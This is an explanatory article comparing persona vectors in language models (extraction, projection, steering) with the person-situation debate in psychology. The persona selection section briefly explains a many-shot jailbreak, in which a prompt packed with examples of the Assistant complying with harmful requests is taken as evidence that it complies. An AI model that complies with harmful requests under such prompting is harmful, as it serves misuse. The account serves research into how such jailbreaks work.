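# Do persona directions in language models capture stable dispositions or momentary states?

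## What a persona direction is and what about it could be stable

A persona direction, also called a persona vector, is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or warmth, or to a role, such as librarian or pirate. Researchers use it to measure how strongly a trait is present while the model writes, and to strengthen or weaken the trait by changing the activations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most later work follows, and applies it to traits that include evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, or make up facts.

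Trait words normally describe lasting tendencies, so someone who flatters a colleague once is not yet a flatterer. But a reading from a persona direction comes from one moment in one conversation, and it is an open question whether such readings show how a model tends to behave or only what it is doing at that moment. The answer depends a good deal on what is supposed to be stable.

### Tokens, layers and directions

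A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector, so the vector accumulates information. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes two steps inside each layer. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step combines and enriches the information already in the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

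Training sets a model's weights, which then stay the same through every conversation. The activations, meaning the values in the residual stream, are new for every token, so a text of 11 tokens sends 11 vectors through the same weights. Persona directions are directions in the space of these activations. A reading along one therefore measures a temporary state, although the weights that produce it are fixed.

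The idea that a trait could correspond to a direction comes from the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits its modern form to Elhage and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The definition of "feature" remains unsettled, and "linear" has more than one meaning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three: a simple classifier can read a concept off the activations, adding a direction to the activations changes the output, and the activations as a whole are a sum of such directions. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others, so a direction that is good for reading a trait may be poor for steering it.

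### How researchers extract a direction

The pipeline starts with a description of the trait in ordinary language. A language model uses it to write pairs of opposing instructions, along with questions that give the trait a chance to show. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applied this method to eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For empathy, one instruction told the model to respond with deep understanding and genuine care, and the opposing one told it to stick to facts and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. One question was about a close friend who had just lost their job. Five pairs of instructions and 40 questions gave 400 answers.

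A second model then judges the answers. Karny and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. They kept answers to the empathetic instruction only if they scored above 50, and answers to the cold instruction only if they scored below 50. This filter matters because models sometimes ignore or refuse an instruction. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also had their judge check that each answer was coherent, and they consider the filter necessary for getting a meaningful direction.

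The researchers next run the surviving answers through the model and record the residual stream. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers in each group. The persona direction at a given layer is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without the trait)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as the language and the topics of the questions, and keeps everything that differs. If the empathetic answers are also longer, v partly reflects that difference in length.

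This recipe leaves several choices to the researcher. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed three versions of each direction, one from the prompt tokens, one from the response tokens and one from the last prompt token alone, and used the response version in its experiments. Karny and colleagues compared all the layers and chose layer 20. Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with models that had not yet been post-trained and so did not follow instructions in the usual way. They described a character named Alex who acts with intent to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

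Extraction can also fail when a model refuses to express the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" direction from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because it refused to write any evil answers, which left nothing to average. A direction taken from a fine-tuned variant still worked on the original model, so a failed extraction does not show that the model lacks the direction.

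In the standard pipeline, the model gives every answer under instructions to act a certain way. Extraction therefore contrasts two induced states, neither of which has to resemble how the model behaves without such instructions. Researchers have to measure separately where the model falls between those states by default.

### Projection and steering

To measure a position, researchers project the current activation a onto the direction v. Geometrically, they drop a perpendicular from the activation to the line along v and see where it lands:

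s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

Here a · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations average (4, 5) over answers with the trait and (1, 1) over answers without it. Then v is the difference, (3, 4), and its length is 5. If the activation at some token is (2, 1), its position along v is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.

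This token's score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores on the same scale. Answers with the trait average 6.4 and answers without it average 1.4, so even though the score is positive, it is close to the average for answers without the trait.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation h while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 0.5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.5, 3), and its position rises from 2 to 4.5. The part of the activation at right angles to v stays as it was. A negative α pushes the other way. Because the typical size of activations differs between models and changes during training, Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a scaled version:

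h′ = h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

In this version, μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so c = 0.1 means a push one tenth that long. Scaling by μ makes pushes comparable between models.

Both formulas work in practice, within limits. Karny and colleagues had a model write system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 5, and took a reading at the last token of each prompt. The requested level accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the readings for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34 percent for hallucination. This check is useful, but it doesn't compare the readings with what the model went on to do.

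Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, extracted an altruism direction from the open model Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model play the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give away. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a steering coefficient of 3.

### Four questions about stability

A persona direction can stay fixed while the readings along it change at every token, just as the markings on a thermometer stay in place while the mercury moves. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the usual assumption that the projection rises as the property becomes more present. This assumption doesn't require the property to last. If a sycophancy direction stayed identical through years of use, that would not show that the model is sycophantic or has any other stable disposition. Readings that change sharply don't show that the direction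 is a bad one, either.

People who ask whether a persona direction is stable may be asking whether it keeps its meaning. The formula gives a number even if that meaning has changed, and the change can't be detected from the number alone. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to simple questions. They then told the model that it was opposite day and added a few examples of reversed answers. False answers now lay on the side of the direction where true ones had been. This direction was for factuality, not character, but using a trait direction also assumes that its meaning stays the same. If the meaning reverses in some contexts, the direction is a poor measure of the trait, even if the direction itself is fixed.

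Whether the model's position along a persona direction is stable is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the time span. Beckmann and Butlin note that readings of this position fluctuate from token to token even while a model keeps one recognisable character. Over longer stretches, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that some conversations move a model steadily away from its default persona. An average over thousands of conversations could still be very steady. Readings also depend on whose words they are taken from. When Beckmann and Butlin held a model near its default persona during its own turns, the readings on the user's turns hardly changed, which suggests that the model also uses the direction to represent the user.

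The effect of steering along a direction could also be stable, but the same push often has different effects in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues report that steering along one direction can have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation. The effect also depends on how strongly the model already shows the trait. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along directions for 53 traits, the judge's score rose by about 21 points on average for 19 general traits, such as sarcasm. It rose by less than 4 for nine traits of task-oriented work, such as resourcefulness, since the model already showed these strongly without steering. When Sun and Zhang pushed hard against altruism, the model's offers in two of their games went up, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents negative coefficients as a way to suppress unwanted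 traits.

The final question is whether the behaviour itself recurs. Steering experiments cannot answer this, because a disposition is what a model does repeatedly when no experimenter is steering it. Psychologists similarly distinguish traits from states, and *Personas Are Not People* (2026) treats behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation and noise. To estimate the stable level, researchers need to observe the model on many occasions.

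Researchers also need to decide which behaviour to count. Sun and Zhang steered their model toward forgiveness in a game where a partner had betrayed its trust. The model's choices became less forgiving. It spoke of carefully rebuilding confidence and sent its partner smaller sums, around $30. The judge still rated its answers as more forgiving, so someone who measured only tone would have concluded that the steering worked.

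Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A direction may keep the same meaning while the model's position along it changes sharply with each new user. A model may also consistently flatter every user, while a direction extracted in one setting fails to detect the flattery in another.

### What plays the part of the person

Researchers studying human personality know who has it, but those studying a language model have to choose what to attribute a personality to. The weights, a single conversation and the persona are more promising candidates than the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin point out that successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

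The weights are the same for every user and do not change as people talk to the model. Critics argue that the weights produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no coherent character fits them. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk instead to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation thread.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged and edited only the stored activations from the model's own earlier turns, shifting them by about 15 percent along the direction that marks the default persona. When asked who it was, the model said it was a ghost in the machine in all ten trials with the original activations, and a language model in all ten with the edited ones. The result is preliminary, but it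 suggests that the model carries a state from turn to turn that lasts longer than a moment but, unlike the weights, ends with the conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin also take the persona seriously as a candidate, either within one conversation or across all conversations in which it is active. The wider version requires personas to form separate regions in activation space with real boundaries between them, and the evidence for such regions is so far partial. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, distinguishes a model's character from its bearer. Experienced listeners can recognise an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour, but a good imitator can also produce such a solo. On Loi's view, a model's character may be like that style. Different bearers can share it, and one bearer can change its character.

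The choice of what counts as the person changes how we interpret the same data. A model might be warm in one conversation and cold in another. If the weights are the person, that person is inconsistent, or at least behaves differently in different situations. If each conversation is a separate person, both may be stable. If the Assistant persona is the person, the cold conversation might not count, because another character was speaking. But unless researchers can tell which persona is active without looking at the behaviour in question, this last option makes the Assistant consistent by definition. Developers release weights, so asking what a released model will do across many conversations means asking about a disposition of the weights.

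### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, presents a theory that connects the weights, the persona and the conversation. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text by many writers about many characters. To predict what a character will say next, the model has to learn what that character is like. On this account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss even though he isn't real.

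In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining leaves a probability distribution over personas, and post-training updates it as if each training example were evidence about who the Assistant is:

weight of a persona after training ∝ weight before × probability that this persona would give the trained response

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with equal weight on a candid Assistant and a flattering one. It then trains on a response that the candid character would give with probability 0.8 and the flattering one with probability 0.2, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If the early turns of a later conversation are four times as likely to come from the flattering character as from the candid one, the weights become equal for that conversation. The next conversation starts again from 0.8 and 0.2.

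On this account, a model has both a disposition and a state. The disposition is the distribution that training leaves in the weights, and the state is that distribution conditioned on a particular context. Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in all contexts. They explain one kind of jailbreak this way, arguing that a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies.

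Part of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from internal directions. Features that are active when people in the training text flatter or keep secrets also make the Assistant flatter or keep secrets when researchers add them to its activations. Marks and colleagues caution that representations a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns later. Researchers would then find mostly evidence that favours the theory. They also leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does, or whether post-training creates goals that belong to no character. Anthropic expects post-training to keep growing, as it did during 2025, and models may come to resemble characters less as it does. Directions extracted by asking a model to play a part could then miss some of the causes of its behaviour.

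## The dispute over whether people behave consistently

Psychologists have argued since the 1920s over whether people have stable characters. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the common expectation that an honest child will be honest in class, at home and on the sports field. They gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in different settings. In one test, they secretly copied the children's answers and then let the children mark their own papers. Children who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely than others to cheat in a different one.

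Theodore Newcomb found much the same for extraversion. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts how Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s. Daily records covered behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals and how often he worked or played alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, and the most common value was zero. The result shocked Newcomb, who later became a social psychologist.

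These correlations measure cross-situational consistency, which is how well people keep their rank relative to one another from one situation to another. If the boys who talked most at meals also talked most during lessons, the correlation would be close to 1. If a boy's rank at meals didn't help predict his rank in lessons, it would be 0. The correlation could be 1 even if all the boys talked far more at meals than in lessons.

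### Mischel's case against broad traits

Mischel (1968) brought together four decades of such findings in *Personality and Assessment*, the book that set off the person-situation debate. In it he introduced the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding when they compared a trait score from a questionnaire with anything other than another questionnaire. Funder (2009) quotes the passage in full in *Persons, behaviors and situations*. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people on one measure that the other can account for, so the questionnaires accounted for 4 to 9 percent.

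Mischel also reviewed studies that correlated people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, puts the highest of these correlations at about 0.3 to 0.4. These low correlations were a more serious problem for trait theory than the questionnaire findings. Inaccurate self-descriptions can explain why a questionnaire predicts behaviour badly, but they can't explain why the most talkative guests at a party are often not the most talkative people in a seminar.

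Many psychologists read the book as an attack on the idea of personality. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, gives "not much" as Mischel's answer to how important personality is. But by his own account, he thought that researchers had looked for stability in the wrong place, because they assumed that a conscientious person would be more conscientious than other people in every situation. Different situations mean different things to the same person, and someone who notices the difference has good reason to act differently.

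Mischel rejected the broad traits that many of his colleagues believed in, but he never claimed that people have no lasting characteristics. In his 2004 retrospect, he recalls a student telling him that a state licensing examination in psychology had asked which psychologist does not believe in personality, and that the correct answer was Mischel. He commented that the question could stand if "personality" meant broad traits described by adjectives that ignore the situation.

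### Averages of many occasions

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single observations are unreliable. A person may be late once because of a broken-down bus. Over a month of appointments, such accidents tend to cancel out, and what remains is closer to how punctual the person is. A formula from the early twentieth century, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the size of the effect. If single observations correlate at r, then averages of k observations correlate at:

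r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.20 and k = 10, this is 2.0 / 2.8, or about 0.71. With k = 30, it is 6.0 / 6.8, or about 0.88.

Averaging raises the correlation because it shrinks the part of the variance (the spread in scores) that doesn't come from lasting differences between people. A correlation of 0.20 between single occasions means that lasting differences account for 20 percent of the variance and everything else for 80 percent. Averaging 10 occasions leaves the lasting part at 20 but divides the rest by 10, to 8. Lasting differences then make up 20 parts out of 28, or 71 percent. Even Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 would rise to about 0.77 if someone compared each boy's average over 21 situations with his average over another 21 of the same sort.

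Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, found this pattern in daily life. They collected reports of feelings from 42 people on a total of 3,512 randomly sampled occasions. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's averages were mostly stable over time and consistent across situations. Some people were also more consistent than others, and those who responded consistently across one pair of situations tended to do so across other pairs.

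Nobody disputes the arithmetic, and Mischel accepted that averages reveal real differences between people. His objection was that an average tells us little about what someone will do next. The same assumptions give the correlation between a person's average over k occasions and a single new act:

correlation with one new act = √(r × r_k)

For r = 0.20, an average of 10 occasions correlates with a new act at 0.38, and an average of 30 at 0.42. Adding more occasions can't raise the correlation above √0.20, or about 0.45. An average of 30 occasions predicts another such average very well but the next single act only moderately.

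Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare averaging people's behavior across situations with the study of climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but meteorologists who studied only such averages would learn little about what makes the weather change and would forecast it poorly.

### How large is a correlation of 0.30?

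In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer disputed the idea that correlations of this size are small. They converted the results of some of the best-known demonstrations of the power of situations into correlations. The demonstrations included Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed orders to give electric shocks, and studies of whether bystanders help someone in trouble. The effects were about 0.36 to 0.42. Critics who dismissed traits because of correlations of 0.30 or 0.40 would have had to dismiss these experiments as well.

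Funder adds that a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 is enough to make correct yes-or-no predictions 65 to 70 percent of the time. This accuracy is 0.5 + r/2, assuming that half of the people do the thing and the predictor also splits them into halves, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. He also cites an argument that correlations can hardly be much higher if behaviour has several causes. If n independent causes contribute equally to an act and nothing else does, a trait that is one of them correlates with the act at 1/√n, even when measured perfectly. That is 0.41 for six causes and 0.30 for eleven.

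The comparison with Milgram is a fair reply to people who thought that situations explain behaviour and traits do not, but it doesn't show that people keep the same rank order from one situation to the next. Mischel and Funder also agree that a larger effect of the situation doesn't have to mean a smaller effect of the person. If an experimenter's orders made everyone twice as obedient, the situation would have a large effect, and the most obedient person would still be the most obedient.

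Some situations, however, reduce the differences between people. Psychologists call a situation strong if nearly everyone understands it the same way and has the same reasons to act alike, as at a red traffic light. A weak situation, such as a free afternoon, leaves people room to differ. Researchers can therefore learn little about anyone's traits from uniform behaviour in a strong situation. At a summer camp that Mischel and his colleagues studied, only one child all summer was physically aggressive after being praised by an adult. Researchers could learn almost nothing from the children's responses to praise about which of them were more aggressive, although the children differed a good deal in other situations.

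### Stable over time, variable across situations

Someone can behave the same way whenever one kind of situation recurs and still behave quite differently in another kind, but the debate had not distinguished consistency over time from consistency across situations. Mischel and Philip Peake separated the two in a study of 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota, published in 1982. Other undergraduates first told them which behaviours count as conscientious at college and where they occur. Observers then recorded the students' behaviour repeatedly over a semester, in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library.

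The students' behaviour varied a great deal from one type of situation to another, much as that of Newcomb's boys had, but it was stable over time within each type. A student might be reliably more conscientious than most in one type of situation and reliably less so in another.

This matters for Epstein's argument because the result depends on which occasions a researcher averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of the variance comes from differences between people that hold everywhere, 30 percent comes from lasting differences that appear only in one kind of situation, and 50 percent changes from occasion to occasion. Two observations in the library then correlate at 0.50, and one in the library correlates with one in the dormitory at 0.20. Averaging 10 occasions in each place cuts the variance that changes between occasions from 50 to 5, which reduces the total from 100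 to 55. The correlation between two library averages rises to 50/55, or 0.91, while the correlation between a library average and a dormitory average rises to 20/55, or 0.36. Averaging more occasions in the same two places could not raise the second correlation above 0.40.

If the researcher instead observes one occasion in each of 10 different kinds of situation, the situation-specific part shrinks as well. Averages from two such sets correlate at 20/28, which is Epstein's 0.71. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the right answer only if the researcher samples the full range of situations the trait word covers. Many observations in one setting can give a very stable score that is a poor guide to behavior in other settings.

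The Carleton study also bears on why people believe so firmly in stable characters. Mischel and Peake found that students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across types of situation than the rest, but their behaviour within each type was more stable over time. This contradicted Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen's 1974 suggestion that some people are consistent on a given trait and know it, but studies hide them by grouping them with people who are not. Mischel and Shoda later reanalysed the data, comparing each student's pattern of highs and lows across situations at different times. The patterns correlated at close to 0.5 on average for students who saw themselves as consistent, and negligibly for the others. People who call themselves consistent may therefore be correctly describing a recognisable pattern in their behaviour.

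### If-then profiles at a summer camp

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such patterns in a much larger set of observations, which they reported in 1994. They studied 7- to 13-year-olds at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, particularly with aggression and self-control. Trained observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

Earlier researchers had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork, but a child may meet both teasing and kindness in the dining hall. Shoda and colleagues therefore asked children and staff to describe other people at the camp, and noted the conditions they added unprompted, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The most prominent features of these conditions were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was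 an adult or a child. The researchers used these features to choose five situations. In the three unpleasant ones, another child teased or threatened the child, an adult gave a warning, or an adult imposed a time out. In the two pleasant ones, another child made a friendly approach or an adult gave praise.

They then had to separate a child's own pattern from the pattern that everyone shows. Most children are more aggressive after teasing than after praise, which says nothing about any one of them. For each situation, the researchers converted a child's behaviour into a score relative to the other children:

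z = (child's rate − average rate in that situation) / standard deviation in that situation

A score of 0 means the child behaved like the average child in that situation, and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average. The five scores form what psychologists call an if-then profile, which describes patterns such as "if an adult gives a warning, then this child becomes unusually aggressive." The researchers computed each profile twice, from two separate sets of encounters, and correlated the two. If a child's variation across situations were only noise around a general level of aggression, these correlations would average zero.

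One child, number 9, was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression after a warning from an adult, but below average when another child made a friendly approach. The two versions of this profile correlated at 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive, compared with others, after friendly approaches and not particularly so after warnings, with a correlation of 0.49. A correlation over five situations is imprecise for any one child, so the group averages are better evidence. Mischel and Shoda report these averages for the five situations and for the three unpleasant ones alone:

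| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | not computed | 0.32 |

Average profile stability across the five situations was significantly above zero for all four behaviors. Across only the unpleasant situations, it was not significantly above zero for whining and prosocial talk. The profiles for verbal aggression and compliance were as stable across the unpleasant situations as across all five, so the children were not simply reacting to whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant.

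These results contradict the idea that all variation around a person's average is error. They also show that two children with the same average can need different responses from adults, for example if one attacks when an adult gives a warning and the other attacks when another child wants to play. But an average of 0.47 could still include a lot of noise, and 0.19 is weak. The children had also come to the camp because of their difficulties and lived there under close supervision, which may have made their patterns clearer than they would be elsewhere.

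More recently, *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* examined 28,692 days of smartphone use by 780 people, comparing daily profiles of how often and how long each person used each app. Profiles from the same person were much more alike than profiles from different people. A statistical model trained on six days of use per person identified the right user out of all 780 about 36 percent of the time from how often they opened each app, and 38 percent of the time from how long they used it. Guessing would succeed about once in 780 attempts. The study measured behaviour directly rather than through self-reports, although a pattern of app use may reflect a person's job and habits as much as their character.

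### A stable system behind changing behaviour

Mischel and Shoda explained these profiles with their cognitive-affective system theory, which describes personality as a network of a person's ways of interpreting events, expectations and beliefs, emotions, goals, and plans and skills for acting. A feature of a situation, such as criticism, activates some parts of the network, and these activate or inhibit others until the person acts. The active parts change all the time, but the connections between parts stay largely the same. The same feature therefore tends to set off the same sequence, which produces a stable if-then profile.

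Mischel gives the example of people who are highly sensitive to rejection and anxiously watch their partners for signs of it. If a partner pays attention to somebody else, they may read this as a lack of love, brood on it and become angry or controlling. At other times they are exceptionally caring, and overall they may be no more likely than others to show anger, so a researcher who averaged their anger over a month might find nothing unusual.

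Mischel uses the theory to explain consistency in both the average height of a person's profile, which Epstein's method measures, and the profile's shape. Computer simulations of such networks have produced both kinds of consistency, which shows that a single stable system could generate them but not that people have such a system.

Funder accepts that people vary in their own ways across situations, but doubts how much this adds. To find an if-then profile, researchers first have to remove people's general levels and the usual effects of the situations, then look for a pattern in what is left, much of which is error. He cites a study by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff (2008) in which general levels of behaviour had a stability of about 0.80 and individual profiles about 0.30. Funder points out that critics once used the same figure of 0.30 to discredit traits.

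He also worries that narrow traits don't explain behavior. If Mary is dominant at work but not at home, a psychologist could give her a separate trait for each place. At home she may decide how to spend money but not what to have for dinner, which would require two more traits. Each division makes prediction more accurate, but saying that she dominates meetings because she has a tendency to dominate meetings explains nothing. A broad trait such as extraversion leads to predictions about different things, like energy and a taste for loud music, and these predictions could turn out wrong.

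That objection applies to a mere list of situations. It is weaker against a theory that specifies which features matter and why, because such a theory can be used to predict behavior in new situations. For example, people who are sensitive to rejection should react to new signs of it, even in places where nobody has observed these people before. Whether psychologists can identify such features well enough to make good predictions is an empirical question.

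### Traits as distributions of states

Fleeson studied the problem in experience-sampling studies. Participants carried a small electronic device for a few weeks and, several times a day, rated from 1 to 7 how well each of five traits described their current behaviour. The traits were extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. These are a version of the Big Five, the traits that personality psychologists most often measure. Each rating describes a state, and a person's ratings for a trait form a distribution that shows how often they acted at each level of that trait.

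Fleeson found that a typical person's distribution was wide. The same person's behaviour varied more from occasion to occasion than people's averages varied from one person to another. It varied about as much as their emotions, which we normally think of as passing states. Yet the correlation between people's averages in one week and their averages in another was typically about 0.9.

Both results can be true because they concern different quantities. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier research, 18 to 33 percent of the variance in Big Five states lies between people. The remaining 67 to 82 percent lies within people and includes measurement error. If the share between people is 25 percent, two ratings of the same person at random moments should correlate at about 0.25. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives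 a correlation of 7.5 / 8.25, or 0.91, between weekly averages of 30 ratings, close to what Fleeson found.

On this view, a trait is a distribution of states. An extravert's states are more extraverted on average, but an extravert still spends a good deal of time acting like an introvert. Two people can have the same average but different spreads, and Fleeson found that people differ reliably in how much their states vary. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (Lindner, Aschwanden and colleagues, 2021) sets out whole trait theory, which grew from this work. Besides describing traits as distributions, the theory explains people's states by the situations they meet and how they interpret and respond to them. This explanation brings it close to Mischel and Shoda's theory.

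*How Stable, Really?* (Gori, Dewey and colleagues, 2022) describes two college students, called Bob and Alice, who rated their traits and moods on a handheld device up to 24 times a day for about a week. On a scale of 1 to 100, the standard deviation of Bob's ratings averaged 12.8 for traits and 9.3 for moods. Alice's averaged 14.4 and 13.2. Their average ratings over the week were generally close to their scores on paper questionnaires before and after. Two students are too few to show what is typical, but the pattern matches that in the larger studies.

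Nearly all of these data are self-ratings, which is a weakness. Someone who thinks of herself as warm may rate herself as warm at any given moment, which would make her averages look more stable than her behaviour. Lindner and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, trait questionnaire scores correlated at 0.18 to 0.56 with averages of the corresponding daily states. These studies typically asked people to rate themselves on adjectives such as "energetic" or "warm". In a study that had people tick off specific acts from a list, such as going out to socialise, the associations were only about 0.13 to 0.27. The methods differ in other ways too, but part of the agreement between traits and states may come from using similar words to measure both.

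### Latent state-trait theory

Fleeson's comparison splits variance into a part between people and a part within them, but the part within mixes real changes with errors of measurement. A person who reports feeling more confident on Tuesday may have become more confident, or may just have read the question differently. Latent state-trait theory separates the two. It treats every observed score as a sum:

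observed score = lasting trait + occasion effect + error

The trait is the person's level apart from the occasion, and the occasion effect is how far their true state departs from that level at that time. These parts are "latent", meaning that researchers can't observe them directly, so they estimate them by asking the same people several questions on several occasions. If a person's answers all rise together on Tuesday, this points to an occasion effect, while a rise in only one answer counts as error in the model.

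In the models that psychologists use, the three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The theory defines two shares of the total:

consistency = variance of trait / (variance of trait + variance of occasion effect + variance of error)

occasion-specificity = variance of occasion effect / (variance of trait + variance of occasion effect + variance of error)

Together they make up the reliability of the measure, the share of variance that isn't error. "Consistency" here means the share of variance that comes from lasting differences, whereas Newcomb and Mischel used the word for agreement between different situations.

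A measure can be very reliable and still reveal little about traits. A good thermometer, for example, accurately measures a fever that is gone in a week. *Beyond stability* (1992) argues that if differences between people on a reliable personality test change strongly over a few weeks or months, the test has probably picked up moods, motives or other passing states.

Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, apply the method to narcissistic admiration, the tendency to keep up a grand view of oneself through self-promotion. The data come from 114 working adults who received questions twice a day on ten weekdays and answered about 11 times each. They rated how well words such as "glorious" and "brilliant" described how they felt at that moment. For the whole six-item scale, consistency was 0.811 and occasion-specificity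 was 0.138. These add up to a reliability of 0.949, leaving 0.051 for error.

The questions were about the present moment, but the answers mostly reflected lasting differences between people. Nacke and Mayer conclude that this casts doubt on whether the scale measures a state at all. The wording of a measure evidently doesn't determine what it measures. Researchers also can't assume that this share is the same for other traits, since it is much lower for Big Five states.

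The changes over time were real, although they contributed little to the overall differences in the data. The occasion effect made up 73 percent of the variance within a person (0.138 / (0.138 + 0.051)), so the scale could detect fairly well when someone felt more or less grand than usual.

In the basic model, if researchers don't record each person's situation, the occasion effect combines the situation's effect on everyone with its particular effect on that person. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, explain how to separate the two by measuring everyone in the same known situations on more than one occasion. In their example, 425 people answered questions about negative emotions on two occasions about 11 days apart. On each occasion, they answered once for everyday life offline and once for life on the internet.

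The model estimates one trait level for each person's offline life and another for their online life. If everyone is calmer online by the same amount, for example, the difference is an effect of the situation. If some people are calmer online and others more anxious, and the pattern repeats 11 days later, it is a lasting interaction between person and situation. The correlation between the two trait levels shows how consistent the trait is across the two settings, without the noise that lowered correlations in Newcomb's time. In effect, the model measures both Epstein's averages and Mischel's if-then profiles in the same data.

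### What psychologists now agree on and what they still dispute

Few researchers still defend either extreme. Tinhof and Mayer describe a broad consensus that both the person and the situation are essential for understanding behaviour. According to Fleeson, those who stressed traits now accept that traits predict single acts poorly, and those who stressed situations accept that traits predict average behaviour over longer periods very well. Traits also help to predict marital satisfaction, success at work and how long people live, which is hard to explain if traits are only labels in the mind of an observer.

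Psychologists can agree that both matter and still disagree about what a trait is. Funder expects psychologists to come to see personality as something hidden that behaviour reveals only indirectly. The real test of understanding it would then be predicting what a person does in a new and unusual situation. Mischel also looks for something hidden and stable, but he locates it in how a person processes situations and considers broad traits too crude to describe it. He and Funder would accept the same averages from a study but disagree about what produced them.

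Bauditz and colleagues note that psychologists also lack a generally accepted way to classify situations by their objective features. This makes claims about consistency across situations hard to compare, since two studies may find different levels of consistency only because one researcher chose situations that were more alike. Shoda and his colleagues dealt with the problem by asking people at the camp what mattered to them, but the study's five situations would not suit an office.

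A related dispute is about how much people respond to situations themselves and how much to their own interpretations of them. Someone may often feel anxious because her life is hard or because she sees threats where others see none. Bauditz and colleagues compared a laboratory study, in which 189 people took part in similar online group sessions, with a study of 1,596 people in daily life. In both, people's personality states changed along with how they saw the situation. The researchers think interpretation is the main driver, because the link appeared even when everyone was in much the same situation. In daily life, though, some links were stronger, weaker or even reversed depending on where people were, what they were doing and who was with them. Participants rated both their own state and the situation, so a passing mood could have affected both ratings. Giving people similar sessions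 also can't fully separate the situation from their interpretation of it, though it reduces the differences in what they encounter.

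## The Assistant Axis: a model's position followed through conversations

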